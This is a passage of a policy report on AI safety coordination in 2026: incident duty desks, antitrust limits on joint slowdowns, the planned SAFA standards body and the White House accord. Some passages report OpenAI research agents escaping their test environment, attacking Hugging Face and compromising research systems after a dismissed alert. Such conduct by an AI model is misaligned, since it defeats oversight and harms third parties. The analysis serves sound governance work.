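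In 2025 the Trump administration proposed an ISAC for AI under the Department of Homeland Security, but by early 2026 it had not scheduled the centre's creation. The centre would mainly share information about AI security threats among critical industries such as power and banking. That could have helped Hugging Face warn other potential victims, but might not have helped it find out whose agents were attacking it. The Forum already does part of an ISAC's work for six developers, but does not handle emergencies. Nvidia's alliance has more members but is less than five months old.

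If a small duty desk had existed in July with a phone number for every frontier developer, Hugging Face could have sent it a few technical traces, such as server and account names, after finding the intruder. The desk would have asked each developer to search its records for a match. Hugging Face's evidence included OpenAI's server name, so OpenAI might have identified its agents within hours of the request instead of on 20 July. The intrusion would still have happened, because OpenAI's agents had left their test environment by 8 July and Hugging Face had no reason to call anyone before the attack. But OpenAI could have stopped the agents that later compromised its research systems.

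In the Medicare case, the desk would have helped in the last nine days, because its staff could have phoned the right official in Canberra instead of writing to a public inbox. They could not have made OpenAI find the breach sooner or report it in August.

Such a desk would be cheap by the industry's standards. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and training. At an assumed $250,000 each, they would cost $1.25 million a year, or about 40% of what the Frontier Model Forum took in during fiscal 2025. Six members could cover this by paying about $210,000 more each. Each company would still pay for its own investigators and repairs, so the desk would need no pooled fund.

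Members could avoid the cost of permanent staff by taking turns, with one company's engineers on duty each week. This works for keeping a list of phone numbers but would be a poor way to handle evidence, because an engineer from Anthropic might be the first to learn that OpenAI had lost control of its agents, or the other way round. Permanent staff would be easier to trust, although a company's lawyers would still ask what would happen to the desk's notes if someone sued.

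Getting the developer at fault to report an incident is the harder problem. GIFCT's protocol works partly because anyone can see that an attack is under way and that a video of it exists. When an AI agent escapes from a test, the developer may be the only one able to know, and the developer has the most to lose by calling the desk. Victims have a strong reason to call, so the desk should act on their requests whether or not they are members.

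A developer that found a match could still say nothing, but this would be riskier than failing to volunteer a report. The developer would have received a specific question on a known date, and the victim might later identify the agents some other way, as Hugging Face's evidence eventually allowed. Victims that had not noticed an intrusion, such as Services Australia, would have no reason to call the desk.

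## Antitrust law and the dispute over safety coordination

AI developers are competitors, so US antitrust law limits the agreements they can make to exchange warnings, use a common test or share a duty desk. The law gives them considerable room to share warnings but very little to slow down together. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked the government for an exception. Six days later, paying subscribers sued four developers, alleging that they had already agreed to slow down.

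### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court has long read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the two methods courts use to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

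Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets, rig bids or limit output are illegal *per se*, or in themselves. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the agreement harmed competition, and the court won't hear arguments that it did some good.

Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can then show that it also helped competition, for instance by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

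Safety is an awkward defence under either method. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a 1978 case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, and the engineers could not exempt themselves by arguing that their industry was too dangerous for it.

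Section 1 does not apply to a company acting alone. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed its internal safety tests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). OpenAI needed no antitrust waiver if it made that decision by itself, but if it had promised a competitor to cancel any model that failed, the cancellation could have been evidence against it.

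Exchanging information is not illegal in itself. Courts consider how concentrated the market is and what the companies tell each other, and they are most suspicious of recent, company-specific facts about prices, costs or plans. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains that liability in two federal appeals over pricing software depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. A safety channel pools such information by design, in a market with a handful of leading firms, so its members have to keep what they share well away from anything that affects price or output.

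### From a jailbreak to a slowdown

Courts have had little occasion to apply these rules to AI safety, so the ratings below are estimates.

| Agreement among competitors | How a court would probably judge it | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| To share a jailbreak | By its effects, which are hard to see as harmful | Low |
| To use a common safety test, with each company deciding what to do about the results | By its effects, especially on companies that had no say in the test | Low to moderate |
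| Not to release a model that falls below a common standard | By its effects if the standard is narrow and clearly about safety, but possibly as illegal in itself | Moderate to high |
| To slow development together | Quite possibly as illegal in itself, because it limits output | High |

The antitrust risk of sharing a jailbreak comes mostly from other information shared with it. A developer can pass on a prompt that elicits information about nerve agents, but if it adds that fixing the flaw will delay its next model until March, it tells competitors when to expect that model.

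Companies can use a common test to shut out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit learned that the body behind the US electrical code might approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the body and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, and it failed by four votes. The steel makers argued that plastic was a fire hazard, and some of them may have believed it, but the Supreme Court let a verdict against them stand. AI developers could do something similar by writing a test that only a company with its own data centres can afford to run.

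Agreeing not to release models that fall below a common standard is legally riskier, because each company gives up a decision it would otherwise make alone. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

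If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is little antitrust risk, but a company that pauses alone mostly helps its competitors. A formal agreement to pause could well be illegal in itself. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

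To bind its members to a pause, a coordinating body needs commitments, notices, checks and penalties for cheating, all of which a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed. The body therefore becomes easier to sue as it gains authority over its members' output, at least while that authority comes from the members.

How the companies describe their plan also affects their antitrust risk. Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to slow capabilities together with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timeline. The second would slow development only if the research took people and computers away from building new models, and the companies could not make that shift part of their agreement.

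A court might still treat AI as a special case. The engineers' clients could have sued over a bad bridge, but an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the company responsible. Felstead thinks judges might therefore be more lenient towards pauses triggered by a failed test and monitored by outsiders. Specialists were still debating the point in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel whether a coordinated slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

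### Existing protection

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers technical material such as attack signatures and defensive measures, not prices, customers or strategic plans, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Most of what the Frontier Model Forum's members say they exchange is technical material of this kind. The statement does not obviously cover a warning that a model can help design a biological virus, which has nothing to do with computer security.

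The agencies issued broader guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They were working on a new version in the summer of 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the new version should address. Several groups asked the agencies to protect safety work by AI developers. In the meantime, a company can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan.

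The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection. It exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose, so a customer's antitrust suit over such an exchange would fail. The exemption does not cover price fixing, boycotts or exchanges about future competitive plans. A prompt that makes an AI agent hand over passwords probably qualifies as a threat indicator. A phrasing that defeats a model's safeguard on nerve agents less clearly qualifies, because it does not endanger anyone's computer.

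Congress wrote the 2015 Act to expire after ten years. It lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and Congress then revived it through short extensions, one of which ran to 30 September 2026. Unless Congress has renewed it since, new exchanges have no protection under the Act. Such short extensions also make it hard for a company to base a permanent channel on the Act.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research ventures under the rule of reason. A qualifying venture that notifies the government in time is liable only for actual damages rather than triple damages. A laboratory where several developers build safety tests together could qualify. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research on their own, so it would not protect an agreement to slow research. Since 2004 it has also covered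 bodies that write voluntary standards through open and balanced procedures, though not the companies that take part in them.

The Defense Production Act may be the least discussed option. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and participants can use the government's approval as a defence if someone sues them. Medical suppliers coordinated under such an agreement during the Covid-19 pandemic. AI developers could use the Act only if an administration wanted them to coordinate and provided officials to supervise their meetings.

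### Why a promise from the agencies may not be enough

A policy statement tells companies when the federal agencies are likely to sue. Courts may find it persuasive, but it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim triple damages.

Suppose four developers have 20 million paying subscribers between them, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown reduced the value of each subscription by $1 a month for a year. The loss is $240 million, which the court triples to $720 million. Each defendant can be liable for the whole sum and cannot make the others contribute, so a company with a tenth of the subscribers might have to pay all of it. A 2% chance of paying the full amount has an expected cost of $14.4 million, nearly five times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue for fiscal 2025.

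An informal assurance is worth even less when the officials keep changing. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division stepped down in February 2026. In April her acting successor, Omeed Assefi, declined to comment on the sharing of information to counter distillation but said the division monitored such things, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By September Stanley Woodward was in charge, and Adam Candeub, whom President Trump had nominated in July, was due to take over if the Senate confirmed him.

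### The request for a waiver

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. Only the second required competitors to agree with each other, both on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging". He asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

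The waiver was narrower than the plan because it would let executives discuss how fast AI should advance but would not, by itself, let them agree on a limit. The companies could probably already discuss threats and vulnerabilities without a waiver. Amodei may have meant the waiver as a first stage, with government mediation to follow.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, responded on 15 September. He said he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He said companies that wanted both new regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to protect them from challengers, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious about this", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He compared asking for both to digging a moat.

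Two prominent enforcers from the Biden administration were sceptical too. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing law could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who had run the antitrust division, said that genuine collaboration on safety and security needed no exemption because the law did not forbid it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in *Washington Monthly*, called the industry's request a ruse, although it too proposed a structure for safety talks.

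OpenAI also saw no need for a waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, had just disclosed the company's safety work with Anthropic and Google, and he compared that work to airlines helping one another with safety, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Sam Altman wrote that the company did not need to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

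OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Lehane was talking about work such as sharing and testing, which is at the low-risk end of the table, while Amodei's second step extended to the high-risk end. Both companies could be right, since OpenAI's claim was that its current projects are lawful and Anthropic's was that limits on progress are not.

Woodward said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 statement for AI threats, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He said any frontier developer that wanted a meeting would get one, but none had asked. This weakens the claim that only legal uncertainty was holding the industry back, since a company that badly wanted to clarify its legal position could have asked for a meeting. However, its lawyers may have preferred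 not to describe to a prosecutor a plan that the prosecutor might consider a conspiracy.

The request had apparently grown by October. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Only Congress can create a new exemption, although regulators can interpret an existing one.

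Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already introduced a more modest bill to let AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. By mid-September it had been added to the annual defence bill, according to a person familiar with the matter, but Claims Journal described the chances of any AI proposal passing that year as slim. The bill would protect roughly the same information that is already shared through the Forum's channel and settle the doubt about biological warnings, but it would not legalise a slowdown.

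### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, summarised their claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result.

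The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, but object to competitors deciding together that "competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in the engineers' case. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'* illustrates the distinction with four carmakers. Each may delay its next model to add a safety feature, but they are not allowed to agree that none of them will build a faster car for several years.

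The plaintiffs' main evidence of an agreement is public, which is unusual for a conspiracy. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. The companies can argue that endorsing an essay is not agreeing to act on it, and that Amodei was asking for permission to coordinate because he did not think he had it. The plaintiffs will need facts that point to a commitment, such as private messages about training schedules, but they can demand those messages only if the case survives an early motion to dismiss.

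The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged that competition pressures developers not to slow down alone and called on the government to support a global effort. The statement is weak evidence, because competitors may lawfully lobby together even for rules that would restrict competition.

Showing harm may be even harder, because the plaintiffs have to compare the AI models that subscribers got with the ones they would have got without the alleged agreement, and nobody knows how good those would have been. They could point to cancelled releases, but then they would have to show that the company would otherwise have sold a model that failed its own safety tests.

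Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still described the suit as new in November, and no court appears to have ruled on it by early December. Even a weak case can affect behaviour, because lawyers at a fifth company now have to consider the complaint before letting its chief executive endorse the next such essay.

### Europe and Britain

EU law is more explicit about agreements to slow technical progress. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' other cooperation, such as their common design for the filler neck of the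 tank that holds the cleaning fluid.

The carmakers had held back a technology that protected the public, whereas a slowdown in AI would hold back one that may endanger it. The difference could matter because companies can defend an agreement under Article 101 by showing that it brings benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable and that competition survives. A slowdown might bring benefits but still fail the test because competition would not survive. British law has a similar test.

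Enforcers in both places also watch how competitors share information. The Commission can act against competitors without proving a formal agreement. In February 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began investigating hotel chains suspected of sharing information through a common data provider, as Mayer Brown reports. Sharing information through a secretariat can therefore still create antitrust risk.

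British guidance on environmental agreements offers a model for AI. Since 2023 companies have been able to bring a planned agreement to the Competition and Markets Authority, which has said it will not fine them if they discussed the agreement with it in advance and the authority raised no concerns. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said she would invite frontier developers to discuss how the EU could help them pace development. Her statement was political encouragement and did not change Article 101.

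### Smaller rivals and cautious lawyers

Smaller developers had reason to worry about the waiver. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The French developer Mistral said some incumbents were using the moment to consolidate their position. If the leading companies agreed on tests that cost $5 million per release, testing one release would cost a company with $5 billion in revenue 0.1% of that revenue, but would cost a company with $50 million in revenue 10%.

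A slowdown that binds only the leading companies would give smaller ones time to catch up. A slowdown would protect the leaders only if it applied to everyone, which is why Ferguson objected to combining an exemption with regulation. Anthropic itself had warned in June that a slowdown might help the least cautious developers.

Fear of antitrust law can also do harm. It led the Forum's members to hold back from discussing how to counter distillation. In the six-firm example, if legal risk raised the cost of sharing from 2 to 3, the discount factor needed to sustain the exchange would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. A firm may also use the law as an excuse to withhold a finding that it never wanted to share.

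The antitrust risk of ordinary safety work seems smaller than feared. The enforcers quoted in September agreed that existing law leaves room for it, and companies have shared jailbreaks and tested each other's models without any known challenge from the agencies. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argued that developers have more room to coordinate than the waiver debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Updated guidance that specifically mentioned AI vulnerabilities, biological warnings and common tests would remove much of the remaining doubt. Smaller companies would have less reason to object to a channel if it admitted any developer that could keep its contents secure.

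Guidance would help much less with a slowdown. Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved in this direction in November by proposing legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Smaller developers would still want to know who helped choose the limits.

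## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the White House accord

In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first sought a standards body under federal oversight, then planned one of their own, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The press reported the plan on 24 September. Five days later, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, each promising to keep its own models under control. By early December the three companies did not appear to have launched SAFA, and nobody had the power to enforce the accord.

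### Hassabis's proposal

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, after a month of improvised intervention by the US government. In June the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). To avoid a similar freeze, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

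In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July, Hassabis proposed a federally overseen standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would have to attract leading experts and pay for large-scale testing. He told Axios that most of its board members should be independent.

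Under his plan, a new model would go through these steps:

1. The developer runs the model on a set of benchmarks. If it scores above the body's thresholds, it counts as a frontier model.
2. The developer voluntarily gives the body access up to 30 days before release.
3. Testers check whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is at stake.
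4. After release, the developer works with the body to repair any critical flaws.

Once the tests had proved reliable, the government could require every frontier model to pass them before its developer offered it in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter. It would write them with the developers at first, but later create private tests that developers could not train their models to pass. In a serious enough situation, it could also coordinate a slowdown.

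TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day, although Elon Musk of xAI called it only a good starting point. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

Some safety researchers thought the plan far too weak. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Zvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who objected that Hassabis would have a body test whether models were dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are". That is a little unfair, since Hassabis did propose eventually barring models that failed testing from the US market. But he did not explain who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, how long it would last or what would happen if a developer ignored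 it.

A pre-release review would also have missed the research model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was not preparing to release it. The attack ended the day before Hassabis published his essay.

### How the government dropped out

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had wanted federal oversight, and the White House had drafted an executive order. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 attributed the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

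The White House then told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved. Their opponents, Meta and Nvidia, could therefore keep the government out by continuing to disagree, and the three companies could offer them little in return for agreeing.

So the three went ahead without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Some of their representatives still hoped the government would take part later.

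### What the working group discussed

The fullest English summary of that report, Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, describes four tasks for SAFA:

- supporting outside organisations that test models before release
- writing guidelines for how developers report safety and security incidents
- defining what developers' voluntary safety promises mean in practice
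- setting qualifications for the auditors who examine models and companies

The third task could be the most useful, because two developers can both promise to test a model "before deployment" when one means before customers get it and the other means before its own staff use it. A common definition of "deployment" would have made clear in advance whether OpenAI's promises covered the model that attacked Hugging Face. The second task could give developers the common definition of an incident that they lacked over the summer.

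SAFA would set standards for outside testers. The four tasks do not include Musk's proposal that competitors examine one another's models, but OpenAI and Anthropic could still test each other's models under a separate contract.

The working group had not decided who would belong to SAFA. 李 reported that the group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models crossed its thresholds. SAFA would set those thresholds, so its founders would have a large say in which competitors needed testing.

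The candidates for chief executive included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. For chair, the group considered the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

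ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. According to 李, they had not formally contacted everyone on the list, and some candidates might no longer be under consideration. The names are therefore a better guide to the companies' strategy than to who will run SAFA. The companies were looking for people with access to both political parties, which would help if they still wanted government backing.

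The plan for SAFA attracted a lot of coverage in September, but by 5 December the companies did not appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a charter. Their target extended into 2027, so they had not missed it, but Hassabis had wanted the body running before the end of the year.

### Testing and pooled funding

The companies have not said how they would pay for SAFA. Hassabis's essay called for substantial industry funding, but for a federally overseen body that would test models itself. The working group was still debating whether SAFA should do its own testing.

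The US government already tests AI models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some members of the working group thought CAISI lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and wanted SAFA to run additional evaluations. Others apparently disagreed, since the group debated the question.

This decision would largely determine whether SAFA needed pooled funding. If it employed 30 people to write standards and qualify auditors, at an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $9 million a year, or $3 million for each of the three founders. Hiring 100 testers at the same cost per person and spending $60 million on computing would raise the budget to $99 million, or $33 million per founder. The total would be close to what the nuclear industry spends on INPO. The computing figure is the least certain, since testing an agent on tasks that take days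 costs far more than asking it questions.

Without its own testers, SAFA would have to rely on auditors paid by the companies they examined. At fairly low cost, it could keep developers from choosing lenient auditors by assigning one to each developer and rotating the assignments every few years. The developer would still pay the bill, but it could not reward a lenient auditor with another contract.

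Another advantage of common testers is that a single team could run the same test in the same way on every model. If two auditors use different tools, a developer that fails can blame the tools, and OpenAI's grading errors in 2025 showed that the tools are sometimes at fault. But if a single team overlooked a danger in one model, it would probably overlook it in all of them.

### How FINRA gets its authority

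FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, but it has powers that no group of companies could create by agreement. US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to it. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and charges them fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. These fees bring in over a billion dollars a year.

If FINRA suspects that a broker has misled customers, its staff can demand the broker's records and testimony. A broker who refuses can be barred from the industry. If a hearing panel finds that the broker broke the rules, it can impose a fine or suspension, or expel the firm. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, and finally to a federal court. The SEC also approves FINRA's rules, and can remove its officers or take away its powers.

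SAFA would have almost none of this.

| | FINRA | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public | Voluntary, with the details undecided |
| Money | Compulsory fees under rules filed with the SEC | Not announced |
| Access to records | Can demand them from members | Whatever developers agree to provide |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None announced |
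| Supervisor | The SEC | None |
| Effect of expulsion | A firm usually cannot continue in business | A developer can continue selling its models |

The last row matters most. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. The same fine would be about 0.004% of the $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September 2026. A developer that size could treat fines as a cost of business. An order to keep a model off the market would be harder to ignore, but SAFA could issue one only if someone else enforced it.

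SAFA would have trouble getting records even before it considered penalties. If it had existed in summer 2026 and asked OpenAI for its alert of 27 June, the company could have refused. A membership contract could require disclosure, but the company could leave if it disliked a request.

The planners can take some encouragement from FINRA's history. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, registered with the SEC in 1939 under a 1938 law, and brokers did not have to join. But the law let members deny outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another, so a firm that stayed out could lose a lot of business. From the 1960s the SEC regulated the outsiders directly. Congress made membership compulsory only in 1983.

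A voluntary body can therefore last for decades if joining is clearly better than staying out. But in the brokers' case, a federal law created the commercial advantage of joining, and a federal agency supervised the body from the start. SAFA's founders would have to find another way to create that advantage, perhaps by persuading insurers or large customers to insist on its tests. Hassabis suggested that prestige would attract developers, since being tested would mark them as leaders. This may work for a small developer that wants attention from investors, but Meta is already prominent and does not need the recognition.

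### The accord's four layers

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The agreement is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

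The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length.

| Layer | What each company should do | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they do not enter other systems in unintended ways | Its own engineers |
| Internal checking | Make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | A separate team of its own staff |
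| Outside assessment | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | An auditor that it engages |
| Board oversight | Have an independent board committee receive reports and ensure that problems are fixed | Its own directors |

Each company runs and pays for all four layers. The accord sets up no common fund, and the signatories have no shared auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Google's auditor could therefore check that the company's monitors detect 90% of simulated attacks while Meta's auditor checked only that monitors existed, and both companies could truthfully say they had passed.

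The four layers would help only if someone recognised a warning. On 27 June OpenAI's internal controls raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. An independent team might have overruled them, and a board committee might have asked harder questions if anyone had told it. Hugging Face would still have received no warning, because none of the layers involves notifying another company.

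The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This is the only part of the accord that requires them to work together, and it specifies no date, chair or secretariat. In *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that this promise might be more important than the four layers, which hardly went beyond what the companies already did. Its reasoning was that the White House might in effect be allowing safety talks that antitrust law had discouraged. A president's signature does not create an antitrust exemption, though, so the companies' lawyers will probably still want to approve the agenda.

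Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI belong to both the accord and the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft and Amazon belong only to the Forum, while xAI and Nvidia belong only to the accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A standard agreed at the accord's meetings would therefore not cover Microsoft and Amazon, which already exchange warnings with the four companies in both groups.

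The accord sets no penalties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that Trump called the accord morally binding and thought AI companies should police themselves. The accord's text allows for later laws. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain what it would do.

A moral obligation can have some force when the public can tell whether a company has kept its word. That would be hard here, because the signatories set no deadline for appointing an auditor and did not promise to publish the auditor's findings. A company could go a year without an outside assessment and say it was still choosing an auditor.

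### What the signatories did next

Anthropic and OpenAI have taken the clearest steps on outside assessment by agreeing, in October and November, to admit evaluators. Both had promised this before they signed the accord, so the agreements are weak evidence that the accord changed anything. Illinois had also passed a law in July requiring leading developers to submit their safety commitments to annual outside audits, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

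Evaluators may have become more careful about what they write down. The Federal Trade Commission disclosed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and it also planned to compel testimony from the evaluator METR, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. Regulators have good reason to ask evaluators what they saw, but if an evaluator's notes can be used in an enforcement case, a developer's lawyers will want to limit what the evaluator sees.

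By early December, the six signatories did not appear to have published any common standard from the meetings they had promised. They may have met in private, and two months is a short time to write a technical standard. The accord set no date for one.

Some signatories had already concluded that voluntary promises were insufficient. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start" on the day he signed it. On 30 November he proposed that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a 60- to 90-day pause before a developer used a new model to build the next one. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

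The same day, Sam Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass humans. Under their proposal, developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had postponed releases and delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks. Anthropic made that decision alone, so its competitors had no obligation to do the same.

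On 4 December executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles for AI. They had helped write the principles, one of which is that those who develop AI and those who deploy it should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) noted that the drafters did not intend the principles to shape a future regulatory system. Hassabis, who had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, was the most prominent supporter from the industry. The companies had now endorsed another set of voluntary promises before building the body that was supposed to define what such promises meant.

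### Meta's position

Before the accord, Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat, Meta argued that neither a public nor a private body should govern AI and that each company should make sure its own products were safe. Huang similarly called safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves.

Signing the accord required little change in Meta's position. The accord states that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, as Meta had argued, and a company can complete all four layers without consulting a competitor. Zuckerberg went further than before by calling the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. He agreed to meetings about standards, but not to join SAFA or follow the standards it wrote.

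Meta has practical reasons for caution. It is not one of SAFA's founders, so competitors would write the first tests. Developers that let anyone download their models would also find it especially hard to follow a rule about fixing flaws after release.

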